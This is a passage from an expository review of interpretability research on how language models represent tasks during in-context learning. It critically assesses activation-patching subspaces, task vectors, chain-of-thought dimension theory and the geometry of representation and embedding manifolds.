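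Their prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, and covered 34 relations, such as country to capital, with 12 demonstrations per prompt and 90 held-out queries per relation. They first patched the whole activation vector at the last token of Llama-3-8B, one layer at a time. Patches in layers 0 to 14 had almost no effect. Recovery appeared around layers 15 to 20 and rose steeply after layer 21. They chose layer 30, near the end of the 32-layer model, where they found a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096, depending on the run.

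They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and on a translation task in Llama-3-8B. In the translation task, demonstrations such as "water → eau" show whether to answer in French or Spanish, without naming the language. The baseline run for this task uses demonstrations in the other language instead of shuffled ones.

| | Llama-3-8B, facts | Qwen2.5-7B, facts | Llama-3-8B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
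| Size of the subspace | 73 of 4,096 | 45 of 3,584 | 92 of 4,096 |
| Accuracy without a patch | 40.0% | 32.5% | close to 0% |
| Whole vector patched | 65.5% | 57.0% | 52.6% |
| Subspace patched | 60.5% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| Complement patched | 40.0% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| Accuracy on clean prompts | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |
| Recovery from the subspace | 78.8% | 83.7% | 40.5% |

In the first column, fewer than 2% of the dimensions restored most of the lost accuracy, and the other 98% restored none. (Tang and colleagues describe the 40% baseline both as prompts with shuffled labels and as prompts with no demonstrations, which need not give the same accuracy.)

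They also swapped relations by taking the activation for an entity from a prompt about one relation and inserting it into a run about another. After they inserted the whole vector, the model gave the answer for the inserted relation in 76% of cases in one direction and 64% in the other, about as often as it normally answers those relations correctly. In a version that controlled for size, swapping the learned subspace redirected 58.8% of predictions, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size, 3.3% for a subspace fitted to an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no intervention. On the translation task, swapping the subspace changed the output language in about 66% of cases, almost as often as swapping the whole vector.

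### Is it the task or the answer?

The subspace is open to another interpretation because the method for finding it selects directions that predict the answer. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of its final activation with that token's output vector. Tang and colleagues paired the layer-30 activation for each query with the output vector of the correct answer's first token, computed the covariance between the two, and kept the smallest set of leading directions that accounted for 98% of it.

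Two layers before the end, the activation for Kenya in a prompt about capitals is probably already close to "Nairobi". The clean and corrupted runs share the same query, so copying those directions from the clean run to the corrupted run would restore the answer whether or not they also carry the rule. The relation swaps have the same problem, because the inserted activation comes from the same entity under the other relation.

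The size of the subspace suggests that it contains more than task information. If each relation had one fixed vector, 34 relations would span at most 34 directions, but the criterion selected between 61 and 74 when Tang and colleagues varied the number of queries and demonstrations. Choosing between French and Spanish needs only one direction, but the criterion selected 92. The extra directions could plausibly encode the answers themselves. The rank of the covariance can't exceed the number of distinct answer tokens, so a dataset with more varied answers could yield a larger subspace for the same set of rules.

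Tang and colleagues do have evidence that the subspace separates tasks. They wrote prompts for five relations in three formats and scored how well the activations clustered, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). Clustering by relation scored 0.41 inside the subspace, 0.11 in the full activation and 0.02 in the complement. Clustering by format scored about zero inside the subspace. Some of the clustering by relation may come from the answers, though, because answers to the same relation resemble each other. Capitals, for example, are all cities.

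The complement also matters more than the headline result suggests. In another experiment, they added the change in activation caused by the demonstrations to a run without demonstrations. With one to twelve demonstrations, adding only the subspace's part of the change gave accuracies of 51% to about 66%, and adding only the complement's part gave 39% to 58%. They conclude that the subspace is the dominant carrier of the task but not the only one. They don't claim that they found the full circuit, that the circuit is low-dimensional, or that one subspace explains all prompting.

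### How a subspace patch can mislead

Tang and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues, who showed that patching a subspace can steer a model even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. For example, suppose an activation has two entries. The first is $1$ in the clean run and $-1$ in the corrupted run, but no later layer uses it. The second is $0$ in both runs, but the later layers would change the answer if it were $1$. Replacing the corrupted activation's component along $(1,1)$ with the clean one changes the activation from $(-1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, which changes the answer.

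Copying the whole vector does not change the answer, because the second entry stays at 0. Copying only the component along the diagonal direction $(1,1)$ does change it. The difference between the runs is $(2,0)$, and its component along the diagonal is $(1,1)$, so the corrupted activation $(-1,0)$ becomes $(0,1)$. The second entry is now 1, although it is 0 in both normal runs.

The subspace has a larger effect than the whole vector in this example, but a smaller one in all three of Tang and colleagues' settings. They also didn't search for the directions with the strongest effect, a search that would have made such an accident more likely. The illusion is therefore not the best explanation of their result.

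The random control is weak, though. A random 73-dimensional subspace contains on average 1.8% of a vector's squared length, so patching it barely changes the activation. A better control would change the activation as much as patching the learned subspace does.

### Compactness and the regression theory

If the subspace does carry the task, the result confirms the theory's least specific prediction, that task information is compact. Many other accounts predict the same. For example, a model might only need to recognise which of 34 familiar relations the prompt shows, and it could store that choice in a few directions without estimating anything by regression. The result also fits Jiao and colleagues' account, in which the prompt makes one pretraining task more probable than the others.

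The experiment does not test the regression analysis's more specific predictions, which are that error depends on the number of task coordinates $r$ and that irrelevant input features affect the prediction when they are correlated with relevant ones. Testing these predictions would require families of tasks in which the experimenter knows $r$ and can vary it. CounterFact relations have no known $r$, and "country to capital" is not a linear function of a few features of a country.

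The experiments' closest evidence that the subspace coordinates estimate $\beta$ is a plot of how those coordinates vary between prompts for the same relation. The spread shrinks with more demonstrations, mostly between one and four. An estimate of $\beta$ would behave this way, but so would almost any average over the demonstrations, and Tang and colleagues did not fit a rate to the decrease.

### Task vectors

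Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations and inserted the saved vector at the arrow. The saved vector can't contain the answer for corn, because the model computed it from a prompt that ended in "Plum →".

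"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" (Hendel et al., 2023) describes a procedure that copies a hidden state, called a task vector, from a model processing demonstrations of a task into the same model processing a new query without demonstrations. The procedure was tested on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and 18 simple tasks, including translating words, forming plurals and naming capitals. It kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the models reached only 10 to 20% without the vector or demonstrations.

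Hendel and colleagues also set the vector against the prompt. The demonstrations showed one task, and the inserted vector came from another.

| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
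| Present to past | Present to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The models mostly followed the vector. When the researchers read the vectors as if they were final activations, some of the highest-scoring tokens described the task. For translation from French, these included "English", which never appeared in the prompt.

*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) reports that Todd and colleagues independently found such vectors and called them function vectors. Researchers typically compute a task vector by averaging the activations at the arrows over many prompts for one task, which should remove most of the information specific to a single query.

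Hendel and colleagues' task vectors are good evidence that a pretrained model can compress demonstrations into a vector that it then applies to a new input. The networks in the Gaussian and regression proofs also work in two stages, averaging the demonstrations and then multiplying by the query. But a vector of 4,096 entries can hold an estimate with up to 4,096 free numbers, so task vectors alone don't show that the tasks lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with one-token answers, and they don't explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

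### Where one vector is not enough

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration that is a weighted sum of the real ones. They derive this for linear transformers on regression tasks $y=Wx$, where $W$ is a matrix and the label $y$ is a vector. In their prompts, the input, arrow and label are separate tokens, as they are in text.

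In this setting the task vector contains a weighted sum of the inputs, $x_{\text{tv}}$, and a weighted sum of the labels, $y_{\text{tv}}$. One step of gradient descent on that single pair gives an estimate of $W$ proportional to $y_{\text{tv}}x_{\text{tv}}^\top$, so the prediction for a query is

$$(x_{\text{tv}}^\top x_{\text{query}})\;y_{\text{tv}},$$

always a multiple of the same vector. Summing the products $y_ix_i^\top$ over the demonstrations, as the one-layer networks in the proofs do, would keep track of which label belongs to which input. Summing inputs and labels separately loses this.

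Dong and colleagues used the formula to predict that task vectors fail on two-way tasks, such as mapping "hot" to "cold" and also "cold" to "hot", because both words' vectors would have to be multiples of $y_{\text{tv}}$. They built a series of such tasks and confirmed the failure in pretrained models. Inserting several vectors into prompts that still contained demonstrations improved accuracy consistently across a range of tasks.

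Taken literally, though, the formula would also rule out naming capitals, because the vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" would have to be parallel. Yet capitals were among the tasks on which Hendel and colleagues' procedure mostly worked. A language model has already stored the capitals in its weights, so the vector may only need to indicate which relation to look up. Two-way tasks may then fail for the simpler reason that one vector has to stand for two relations at once.

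Small transformers trained on synthetic tasks also form task vectors, but *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that these are often weak and mixed with information about the query. So even on synthetic tasks, training doesn't reliably separate task information from query information. To address this, the paper adds a term to the training loss that rewards the network for forming a separate task vector.

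### Chain of thought as a series of choices

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, bring in low dimension in another way. They treat answering a question as classification, with $m$ possible answers as classes, and inputs that fill a space of intrinsic dimension $r$ (they write $d$). With $D$ training examples, they argue that the error is at most of order

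$$m^{2/r}\,D^{-1/r}.$$

With more classes, each class has fewer examples, so the nearest training example of the right class is further away. The classes also lie closer together, so the predictor has to change more steeply between them. Each effect contributes a factor $m^{1/r}$.

A chain of thought replaces one choice among $A$ answers with several smaller choices, and the errors of the steps add up. If each step has $m$ options, $\log A/\log m$ steps are needed, and the total error is smallest when

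$$m=e^{r/2}, \qquad \text{number of steps}=\frac{2}{r}\ln A.$$

The benefit of a chain depends heavily on $r$. For a million possible answers and $r=4$, the formula gives about seven steps with seven options each, and the error bound is 53 times lower than for answering at once. For $r=30$, it gives less than one step, so the model should answer directly.

Nadgir and colleagues measured the dimension of Qwen3-32B's outputs on 4,407 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on 3,045 passages of Wikipedia text from WikiText-2. At each position they took the model's log-probabilities for the next token, which are closely tied to its last activation, and counted how many principal components (the directions of greatest variation) capture 80% of the variance. The count stayed roughly constant as the text got longer, and it was similar when the model had to give the answer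 immediately. Four other estimators of dimension also gave constant values.

They also measured entropy, which is low when the model is confident about the next token. Entropy was about ten times lower along the worked solutions than in Wikipedia text. When the model had to answer immediately, it was about as high as in Wikipedia text. This fits the idea that a chain of thought breaks a hard choice into easy ones. But the GSM8K solutions are human-written, and the model was only predicting their next tokens, so the measurement does not show that chains the model generates itself have this structure.

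The measured dimension also differs somewhat from the one in the formula, because principal components count straight directions, and a one-dimensional helix needs three of them. A constant number of components supports the assumption that every step has the same $r$, but it doesn't test how error grows with the number of options. Nadgir and colleagues tested that growth on images and on synthetic data. With a vision model on CIFAR-100, the fitted exponent implied an intrinsic dimension of 6.5, compared with an earlier estimate of $15\pm5$.

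The theory also predicts that reasoning can be too long. On GSM8K and MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths. DeepSeek-V3 did the same on most groups of AIME competition problems, but the hardest group had no clear best length. The researchers chose the group boundaries to give the clearest signal. They varied length by instructing the models to explain or double-check each step, which changes more than length. They say these results don't settle whether an optimal length exists.

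None of this is evidence about whether written steps resemble iterations of gradient descent or expectation-maximisation. Each step in Nadgir and colleagues' model narrows down the answer, whereas each step in the Gaussian and regression proofs improves an estimate of the task.

### Curves inside language models

The evidence of low-dimensional structure is clearer for single quantities. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to keep count of the characters in the current line, although it receives only tokens.

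They averaged the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve in those six dimensions. The curve has intrinsic dimension 1 because the count is a single number, but it needs six linear dimensions. The dimension of a linear subspace, such as Tang and colleagues' 73, is therefore a poor guide to the number of quantities that can vary independently within it.

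The model also uses the curve to predict line breaks. Removing the subspace had a large effect on its predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts changed whether the model predicted a line break. Replacing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change the prediction.

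A precise shape is harder to establish. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to a language model's character counts. It explained 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that colours and dates form loops in OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3, and that the years of the twentieth century form a curve in almost exact chronological order in GPT-2 small. Their theory predicts that distance along such a curve is proportional to distance between the concepts. For dates, the correlation was 0.97 using plain circular distance. For years, the plain distance did not fit, but the correlation was 0.99 after they replaced each year with $\log(2019-\text{year})$, 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release. Because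 they chose this scale after the plain one failed, the fit is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

Such simple distances generally fitted the embeddings only after projection onto a few principal components, and the remaining components often had clear structure of their own. So the embedding of a date contains a low-dimensional curve along with much other structure.

### Token embeddings

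The error bounds for manifolds assume that all the inputs lie on a smooth surface, which is a much stronger condition than having a curve for each concept. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this assumption on the input embeddings of four models, which are the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them.

Their test counts the tokens within a given distance of a chosen token. Doubling a small distance multiplies the count by four on a two-dimensional surface and by eight in three dimensions. On a smooth manifold, this growth rate should stay constant as the distance increases, up to a limit that depends on how sharply the manifold curves. A significant change in the growth rate below that limit is evidence against the hypothesis.

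| Model | Tokens in the vocabulary | Tokens where the test rejects a manifold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

These are only about 0.1% of the tokens, but one genuine violation is enough to refute a claim about the whole vocabulary. Failing to reject the hypothesis for the other 99.9% doesn't show that it holds for them. The estimated dimension also varies from token to token. In Mistral-7B, a quarter of the small-scale estimates were 9 or lower and another quarter were 220 or higher.

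Seo and Kim's bounds allow several manifolds with different dimensions, so differences in dimension alone would not invalidate the theory. Sharp points and pinches, which Robinson and colleagues see in plots of Mistral's embeddings, would be a bigger problem, because the proofs need each manifold to be smooth. The evidence for these features depends on an assumed limit on curvature, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting a sample of tokens. If the embeddings bend more sharply than that limit allows, they could still lie on a manifold, but kernel regression would need close neighbours to work well there.

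In-context learning also depends more on representations of whole demonstrations than on embeddings of single tokens. A demonstration such as a film review spans many tokens, which the model combines over many layers before it compares one review with another. Robinson and colleagues argue mathematically that irregularities in the token embeddings can persist into a model's output, but they ran the test only on the embeddings.
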